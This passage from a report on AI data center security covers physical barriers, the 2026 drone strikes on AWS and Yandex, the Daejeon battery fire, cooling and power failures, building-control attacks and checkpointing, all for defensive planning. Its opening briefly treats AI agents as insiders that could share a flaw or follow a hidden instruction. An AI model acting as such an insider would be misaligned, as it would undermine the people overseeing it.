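NIST's draft on AI data centers also counts AI agents as possible insiders. An agent may have a login, read internal documents and change code, as an engineer does. A company can't run a background check on an agent, but it can test the agent thousands of times before giving it access, record every action, and withdraw its permissions.

If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, both may have the same flaw or follow the same hidden instruction. When agents do work covered by a two-person rule, at least one approval should therefore come from a person.

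## Protecting the site: the 2026 strikes on data centers

Employees and contractors have permission to enter a data center, but everyone else has to get past a series of barriers from the edge of the property to the individual rack. Those barriers stop people and vehicles but not airborne weapons, which hit data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026.

### From the fence to the rack

*Data Center Security Principles*, a guide from the Security Industry Association, an American trade group, advises companies to involve security staff before they buy land or sign a lease. This matters because a company can add a fence later but has no control over what is next to the site, such as an airbase.

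| Layer | Whom it delays | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Location set back from roads and likely targets | Someone who wants to approach unnoticed | Anyone willing to cross open ground |
| Fence and vehicle barriers | A trespasser, or a driver with a car bomb | A climber with a ladder |
| Cameras and guards | A burglar who needs time alone | A visitor who looks as if they belong |
| Entry vestibule with two interlocking doors | An outsider who follows an employee inside | Someone with a working badge |
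| Locked hall | Office staff, cleaners and electricians with no work there | A technician assigned to that hall |
| Locked rack | Another customer's technician | The technician who services that rack |

The last two layers matter most in buildings that several companies share. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that an attacker who rents space in one could walk in and plant a spying device or alter the hardware. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks used interposers, which are devices of this kind.

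Barriers slow intruders down, which gives someone time to respond. Suppose a burglar needs one minute to cut the fence, four to force the outer door, three for the hall door and two for the rack. If the first sensor is on the fence, police who take eight minutes will arrive before the burglar reaches the drives. If it is on the hall door, the burglar needs only five minutes after the alarm and will probably escape. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* therefore urges operators to plan with the local police, so that the first officer at the gate already knows what the building is for.

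ISO/IEC TS 22237, an international series of specifications for data centers, has a part on security systems. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers unauthorized access, fires that start inside the data center, and other internal or external events that would weaken the data center's protection. The last category is broad, but Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says most industry standards focus on limiting physical access.

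### Deliveries, repairs and old drives

Hardware passes through these barriers every day. A careful operator keeps delivery drivers to the loading bay, compares serial numbers with the order, and locks new equipment away until someone has inspected it. The work order for a repair lists the machine, the technician and the part. A second person watches the work and checks that the technician removes only that part.

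Removed drives are a particular danger because a single drive can hold a two-terabyte model. A thief who buys that drive from a careless disposal company bypasses any egress limit.

Drives are also hard to erase. Flash drives have spare memory cells that ordinary overwriting can't reach, and a broken drive may not accept commands, although someone with the right equipment might still read it. The safest practice is to encrypt every drive from its first day, destroy the key when the drive leaves service, and shred the drive on site while two people watch and record its serial number. Manufacturers often want failed drives back under warranty, so the purchase contract should let the operator keep them. Network cards and baseboard management controllers need clearing too, because their memory chips may hold passwords and network settings.

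### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, separated from the other zones but within 100 kilometers of them. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

On March 1, 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company's account, which describes three kinds of damage:

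- **Impact.** The strikes damaged the structure of the buildings.
- **Lost power.** The strikes disrupted the electricity supply. In the UAE, a fire also led the authorities to cut power to two clusters of data centers, according to The News' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026). Servers that no drone had touched would have stopped as well.
- **Water.** In some places, firefighting caused further damage.

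The company didn't say how much equipment it lost to each. A thicker roof would help mainly with the first.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which defeated recovery plans built around several zones. Such plans are designed for a local fire or power cut and protect much less against an enemy, who can choose to hit several zones on the same night. AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

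AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in Bahrain, and reported the same for one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

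Most customers had moved before the Bahrain region failed, because AWS had been advising them to since March. The customers who lost data permanently were those with no usable copy elsewhere. DefenseScoop asked whether the three damaged sites held US government or military work, but Amazon did not answer directly.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Russia and Ukraine each attacked the other's data centers. From September 23, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. One of them, the hosting company MiroHost, lost its Kyiv data center, but this affected only about one in 20 of its customers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, explains that MiroHost had reserved computing capacity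 in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

Ukraine then attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine along with maps, taxis, payments and a large cloud business. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление* (2026) lists the October strikes:

| Date | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown; the site held two AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
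| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown of what Yandex calls its largest site |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown; the site held a third supercomputer, Galushkin |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Hit while still under construction |
| October 18 | VK, Leningrad region | VK said its services stayed up |

Payments, taxi orders, email and music failed across Russia, as did systems at shops and restaurants that rented Yandex's computers. Alexander Savitsky, who runs a dating app with 8,000 users, couldn't restore it because his backup database was also in Yandex's cloud, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

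Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months, and had restored the key functions of all its services by the end of October. Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026) reports that Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84 percent could not be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines. These are the company's own figures, and TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data.

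The fate of the supercomputers is disputed. T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science publication, reported that all three were out of service indefinitely. According to its account, summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, the data centers cooled their servers with outside air, which carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. T-invariant said that cleaning could take half a year and that sanctions would make replacing damaged Nvidia A100 accelerators very slow.

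Yandex says that the strikes damaged none of its supercomputers and that it has moved all three to new sites, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (2026). Outsiders can't inspect the machines to check this. Even if Yandex's account is accurate, the strikes interrupted model training, because the machines couldn't do that work while the company was moving and reinstalling them.

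It is also unclear what Ukraine was aiming at in Sasovo, where the data center occupies former premises of a machine-tool factory with customers in the defense industry. The target in Kaluga is less in doubt. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed the strike there and called it part of a "tit-for-tat response" to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

### Why these sites are hard to defend

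Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations) lists size, fixed location and tightly integrated systems as three weaknesses of data centers. An ordinary data center covers about 100,000 square feet. The AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi was to cover ten square miles, nearly 2,800 times as much.

Data centers can't be moved out of range when a war starts. They are also hard to hide, because they need large supplies of power and often water, and their cooling units and generators show up on satellite images, as the Lowy Institute points out. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed where the Abu Dhabi campus was being built.

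An attacker can disable a building full of working accelerators without hitting the servers, by damaging the power or cooling equipment they depend on. Much of that equipment stands outdoors. T-invariant's account of the soot, if correct, is an example of the same weakness, because soot from a fire elsewhere on the site would have reached the racks through the cooling system.

The defender also has to stop nearly every drone. If a site's defenses have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, and the attacker sends 20, the chance of stopping them all is only about 12 percent.

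### What each response costs and stops

The ratings in this table are judgments, apart from the construction cost and the view that remote copies are the cheapest protection for data.

| Response | Cost | What it helps against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in another region | Storage and transfer fees; the cheapest way to protect data | Permanent loss of data | A copy needs computers to run on |
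| Spare capacity at other sites | Accelerators that earn little until an emergency | A long outage after losing a site | Strikes on many sites at once |
| Hardened or underground building | In the US, more than $2,000 per square foot underground | Drones and many missiles | Outside power and cooling |
| Drone detection and interception on site | Equipment, trained staff and legal permission | A few drones | Large attacks and missiles |
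| State air defense | The most expensive, but it can protect a whole area | Missiles and larger drone attacks | Limited supply, with cities and power plants competing for it |

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, recommends paying extra to keep copies of data in a distant region, which he says is the cheapest way to protect it (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). The results in Bahrain and Russia support him.

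Some owners face legal or practical obstacles to keeping backups abroad. Russian military bloggers complain that the country's 2019 "sovereign internet" law makes this harder for Yandex, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Ukraine has put more than 15 petabytes of data from over 60 organizations, many of them government bodies, on Amazon's servers. That protects the data from missiles, but the Atlantic Council (2026) warns that the country now depends on network links that Russia can attack. An AI company should also encrypt any backup of its weights and store the key separately.

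How much spare capacity the company needs depends on how many sites it expects to lose. With five equal sites, it needs 25 percent more capacity than its services use to survive the loss of one, and 150 percent more to survive the loss of three. Yandex had five data centers, and drones hit three. According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, a person familiar with the company's systems told the news site The Bell that losing one site need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three could endanger the core services.

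Russia responded on November 2 with a decree that requires commercial data center operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for a list of essential services. The list has to be short, because if one of five equal sites burned down, the reserves at the other four could take over less than half of its work.

**Underground construction.** Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that a new underground data center costs about twice as much as one above ground. At his price, a concrete shelter the size of an average data center would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The cheapest option he quoted was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million. Hall has a commercial interest, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

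For an AI company in a hurry, the delay from building underground may be a bigger obstacle than the extra $100 million. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus has a budget of $30 billion, or about $3 billion per 100 megawatts. If an underground building of average size could hold 100 megawatts of equipment, the extra $100 million would add only about 3 percent to that. An underground site also needs at least some cooling equipment on the surface to release the heat from the accelerators, and a drone can hit that equipment.

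Operators can protect such equipment more cheaply, though less completely. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets that make it harder to study the site from the air. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone, but aviation law generally forbids operators to jam it or shoot it down without official permission. Jamming also has little effect on a drone that flies without a control signal.

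The UAE is reportedly combining several of these measures. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report published in the Straits Times, is based on six unnamed sources. Four of them said the planned 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains.

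The first phase, Stargate UAE, was expected to stay at its current site, near an airbase that hosts US troops, with added protection against air attack. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was proceeding as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

### Moving a service and moving a training run

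Spreading work across regions suits inference much better than training. Suppose a strike destroys one of three regions where the hospital's model supplier runs its model. If the supplier already has a copy of the weights in another region, enough spare accelerators there that can run the model, and a way to redirect requests, the nurses might notice only a short interruption.

If there are too few accelerators, the supplier can keep part of the service running by switching to a smaller model, limiting the length of answers or giving hospitals priority over hobbyists. After the strikes, Yandex's taxi business prepared for shortages in a similar way, with three plans for different levels of resources. Under the most restrictive plan, the service does little more than find a driver and pass on the order.

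A large training run is harder to split across sites. Suppose a drone destroys the cluster in the earlier example, where a job needs 4,000 accelerators for six weeks, after 30 days of training. If the company had copied the latest checkpoint to another region the night before, it would lose at most a day of work. But it would still need another cluster with thousands of accelerators on one fast network, and ten sites with 400 spare accelerators each couldn't simply replace that. If the company could find only 1,000 accelerators in one place, the remaining 12 days of training would take at least 48.

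Few companies would keep a second large cluster idle for such an emergency. Copying checkpoints protects the work already done, but to stay on schedule, companies have to defend the cluster or build it far from any likely war. Sources told the Russian news outlet RBC that Yandex's three supercomputers work as independent units and can run in different places, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. That makes them easier to relocate than one giant cluster.

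The same tradeoff applies in the UAE. Five separate 1-gigawatt sites could serve as many requests as one 5-gigawatt campus and would be harder to disable all at once. But unless training across distant sites improves, the capacity of the biggest single site would limit how large a model they could train quickly.

### Who should pay for the defenses

Supporters of state protection point out that only governments have air forces, missile interceptors and the intelligence to know when an attack is coming. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that technology companies have no armies or air defenses, however good their security teams are. The analyst Jesse Marks argues that Gulf states already defend oil refineries and desalination plants, and could extend the same protection to data centers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making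 AI data centers an official critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for their physical security.

One argument for making companies pay for air defense is that they chose the location and earn the profits. If taxpayers pay instead, a company has less reason to avoid a dangerous region or buy spare capacity elsewhere. Interceptors are also scarce in wartime, and one that guards a data center is not available for a hospital or a power plant.

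Some people want companies to operate defenses as well. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, calls for a market in private defenses against drones. He told Vesti.ru's *ЦОДы под прицелом* (2026) that Russia had only recently relaxed its ban on selling anti-drone technology to private businesses, and that those businesses have no specialists who can use it. Inexperienced crews could endanger aircraft and people nearby, which is a strong reason to leave shooting to the state or to crews under its direct control.

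A government could operate the interceptors and still charge the companies whose sites they protect, while the companies pay for their own backups, spare capacity, screens and sensors. Customers will probably bear some of the cost in any case. After the October strikes, Yandex standardized its user agreements to exclude liability for events beyond its control, and its list of such events now includes drone attacks.

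## Power, cooling and fire: the 2025 Daejeon data center fire

On September 26, 2025, workers moving backup batteries at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, accidentally started a fire that stopped 709 government computer systems. The center ran services such as resident registration and the post, and was not an AI facility. But AI data centers depend on the same kinds of batteries, switchboards and cooling units, and they use far more power in each room.

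### A safety project that started a fire

The batteries belonged to the center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over when the grid fails. According to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), an official South Korean report, the center opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement. After 2012 it put batteries in the server rooms, and in 2014 it began using lithium batteries. A 2022 fire at a private data center alerted managers to the danger, so they decided to move the batteries back to the basement.

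In September 2026, South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published its findings on the fire. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the two companies that won the contract had illegally passed on the work, and that two firms not registered for electrical work did it. The workers switched off only one of eight battery racks and didn't properly insulate the cable ends. The board presumes that sparks between the fourth and fifth racks started the fire.

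In May 2024 the center refused a fire safety inspection because its server rooms were a security zone, according to the Herald Business. A rule meant to protect secrets therefore kept out inspectors who could have found problems before the fire.

The fire began at about 8:15 p.m. Gas extinguishers went off but had little effect. A damaged lithium cell can keep heating itself and nearby cells, and gas does little to cool it. Water does cool it, but the center asked firefighters to hold back for fear of damaging the computers, and they began spraying only at 11:13 p.m. Staff had cut power to the burning room 11 minutes earlier. They didn't start shutting down the center's other systems until 2:50 a.m., and that took another three and a half hours.

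Kim (2026) reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that the center kept its emergency manual on a single PC. The center's fire drills lasted about ten minutes and didn't include a battery fire.

### Ninety-five days

The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed one server room with 96 systems. Staff shut down the other systems as a precaution. Of the 647 systems that officials counted at first, the public used 436 directly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *436 Public Services Halted*.

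Engineers had to restore the air conditioning and clean soot out of equipment before they could restart many of the undamaged machines. They restored the last system on December 30, 95 days after the fire. The audit board estimated the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including lost working time and costs to the public. The center had estimated 59.7 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

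The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, a storage service that about 125,000 officials used for their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* quotes a ministry official's explanation that it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". One copy would have fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Final reports probably survived in a separate document system, but drafts and notes did not.

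Backups for 237 other systems were no help because they were in the same room as the originals. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of those in the recovery. Staff had no agreed order for restoring services and began with the worst-damaged rooms. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

The government has since sorted its systems by how long the public can do without them. The targets come from Han (2026), in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, and the examples and methods from the committee:

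| Grade | Example | Maximum recovery time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | 1 hour | Two centers run the system at the same time |
| A2 | Epidemic control | 12 hours | A second system stands ready elsewhere |
| A3 | Budgets and accounts | 5 days | Another site holds a continuously updated copy of the data |
| A4 | An agency's website | 3 weeks | Another site holds backups |

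An AI company could grade its work the same way. A model that answers hospitals' questions might belong in A1 or A2, and a research experiment in A4.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity passes through several stages on its way to an accelerator, and a failure at any of them can stop it:

1. **Substation.** Transformers lower the voltage of the power from the grid.
2. **Backup.** If the grid fails, the UPS batteries carry the load, usually for a few minutes, while diesel generators start.
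3. **Distribution.** Switchboards divide the power among smaller panels, which feed the racks. Circuit breakers cut off any branch that draws too much.
4. **Rack.** Power supplies convert the current and lower the voltage in steps, to about 1 volt at the chip.
5. **Cooling.** Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. They need electricity too.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 accelerators in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. A main switchboard handles about 3 megawatts and a panel up to 197.5 kilowatts. The breakers allow short overloads. A panel may tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes, but at 40 percent it shuts off within a minute.

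### Less time and larger swings

Racks of ordinary servers have typically drawn up to about 30 kilowatts, while racks of current accelerators draw more than 100. Air alone can't easily carry away that much heat, so many operators pump liquid to metal plates on the chips. A coolant distribution unit transfers heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's water while keeping the two separate. Operators usually install one more unit than they need, according to the engineering society ASME.

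If the building's cooling fails, the liquid warms up quickly. In a 100-kilowatt rack with 50 liters of water still circulating, the water would warm by 10 degrees Celsius in about 21 seconds. The same rise would take about three and a half minutes in a 10-kilowatt rack.

Losing the pumps is worse, because a high-power chip can then reach its temperature limit in under a second, according to Vertiv's *why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling, but its basic point is sound, since chips overheat if batteries keep them running without the pumps. Cooling can also be hard to restart. Cundall's *why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes cases in Sydney where the returning water was so hot that the chillers struggled to start.

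Liquid cooling can also leak near electronics. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) notes that a cooling system may shut itself down when it detects a leak. The shutdown protects the hardware but interrupts the work running on it, so a false alarm can also cause an outage.

Large training jobs also cause sharp swings in power demand, because thousands of accelerators calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 accelerators might drop from 35 megawatts to 7 within milliseconds. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need about one and a half to three minutes to match that drop. Repeated swings can disturb the grid's voltage and damage equipment.

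Meta smooths these swings by having idle accelerators run meaningless calculations, which slowed training by less than 3 percent but wastes electricity. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that instead uses a battery at each rack or row. The prototype works even if the control software fails, but this design could put batteries back beside the computers, an arrangement the Daejeon center was trying to undo. An operator who chooses it needs fire barriers and a way to isolate each battery.

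### Attacks on the building's controls

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run a building's power, cooling and safety equipment. An intruder who controls them could stop pumps, open breakers or silence alarms without accessing a server. Many of these computers stay in service for decades, and some use old protocols that let them accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network.

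Researchers have found serious flaws in such equipment. In 2022 the security firm Armis reported three flaws in a widely used family of UPS units made by APC, part of Schneider Electric. They could have let an intruder take over a unit remotely, cut the power to everything connected to it, or damage the unit itself. In 2023 the security firm Trellix reported nine flaws in CyberPower's software for managing data center power and in a remotely controlled power switch made by Dataprobe. These could have let an intruder turn off servers or get further into the network. The manufacturers released fixes for both sets, but equipment remains vulnerable until operators install them.

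Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The companies that maintain chillers and generators often connect remotely to diagnose faults, so one stolen password could give an attacker access to the controls at many customers' sites. In 2013, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter the network of the US retailer Target, then stole customers' card details.

### Tenants who strain the power or cooling

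A data center's customers can disrupt its cooling without breaking into anything. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers*, a 2021 review, describes tenants who run unusually hot workloads to overload the shared cooling. It cites a study in which an attack on 2 percent of the servers dramatically affected temperatures throughout the data center. Such attacks are possible because operators often install more servers than their power and cooling could support at full load, assuming the servers won't all peak at once.

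Attackers can also use a data center's power consumption against its operator. *Bit2Watt* (2026) considers a paying tenant with no special privileges whose jobs disturb the data center's electrical equipment. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, with permission, on one of the world's 20 largest supercomputers. They made part of the machine's power draw rise and fall regularly, and measured a swing of 0.2 volts in a laboratory about a kilometer away. A swing that small is harmless, but they controlled only a small share of the machine, and its batteries and flywheels probably absorbed some of the effect.

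Alexakis and colleagues also found that swings can arise by accident. In their model of a shared data center, total power varied by 12 percent of the average when the training jobs had widely differing rhythms. In a mix they consider more typical, three large jobs with similar rhythms used 40 percent of the power, and the total varied by 29 percent. The operator therefore can't assume that a swing is an attack. The team proposes finding the jobs responsible and shifting their timing so that the peaks no longer coincide. This works for both accidental and deliberate swings, but slows the jobs somewhat. Limiting how much one customer can rent also helps, provided the operator checks who is behind each account.

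### Keeping control when something fails

South Korea's new rules require fire-resistant walls between lithium batteries and computers, and ban unrelated power cables from battery rooms. Before anyone dismantles a rack, the operator must also check who is doing the work and confirm that the rack is off. Walls could have kept the Daejeon fire away from the servers, though they would not have prevented the sparks. A survey of 1,459 public facilities in early 2026 found 56 that had not separated their lithium batteries properly.

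Operational technology (OT) belongs on its own network, with no direct route from office computers or the internet. Suppliers should connect only through a monitored gateway that staff open for a particular repair and close afterward. Complete isolation is difficult because the software that manages accelerators needs data on the site's power use. A collector on the OT network can send that data out through a one-way link, so that nobody can send commands back.

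Meta's power management software lowers the accelerators' power when a switchboard approaches its limit. If a server loses contact with the controller, it returns to a preset safe power limit by itself. The software could still act on a false reading from a hacked meter, so the circuit breakers need to work independently of the software.

Staff also need valves and switches they can operate by hand when they no longer trust the screens. Manual control helps with a slow problem, such as a chiller set to the wrong temperature, but it is too slow for a stopped pump. The chips therefore need automatic cutoffs that no network command can disable.

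Drills test whether these measures work. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, has cut all power to its headquarters without warning to test its recovery center. An AI company could start with one row of racks, timing how long staff take to shut it down and then restoring the service from a copy at another site.

### How often to save a training run

If power failures happen at random times, a training run loses on average half a checkpoint interval of work per failure. Saving checkpoints more often reduces that loss, but each save may interrupt training.

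Suppose a job uses 4,000 accelerators, each save stops it for one minute, and something interrupts it once a day:

| Time between checkpoints | Average loss per failure | Time spent saving | Time lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 333 accelerator-hours | 10.0% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 1 hour | 2,000 accelerator-hours | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 2 hours | 4,000 accelerator-hours | 0.8% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
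| 6 hours | 12,000 accelerator-hours | 0.3% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

A formula published by John Young in 1974 gives the best interval approximately:

T = √(2 × C × M)

where C is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. Here it gives about 54 minutes. The calculation leaves out the time needed to restart the job, which adds the same amount to every row.

A fire that destroys the servers also destroys checkpoints stored in the same room, so the company loses all work done since the last copy reached another site. If it copies checkpoints off-site once a day, it can lose up to 96,000 accelerator-hours of work, however often it saves locally.

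Copying checkpoints elsewhere also conflicts with egress limits, which slow a backup as much as a theft. A company with a strict limit needs a separate, closely guarded route for backups, such as a dedicated encrypted link or encrypted drives carried by two people. It should regularly load a copy at the other site and continue training from it for a few steps, because a damaged file or missing key may not show up until then.
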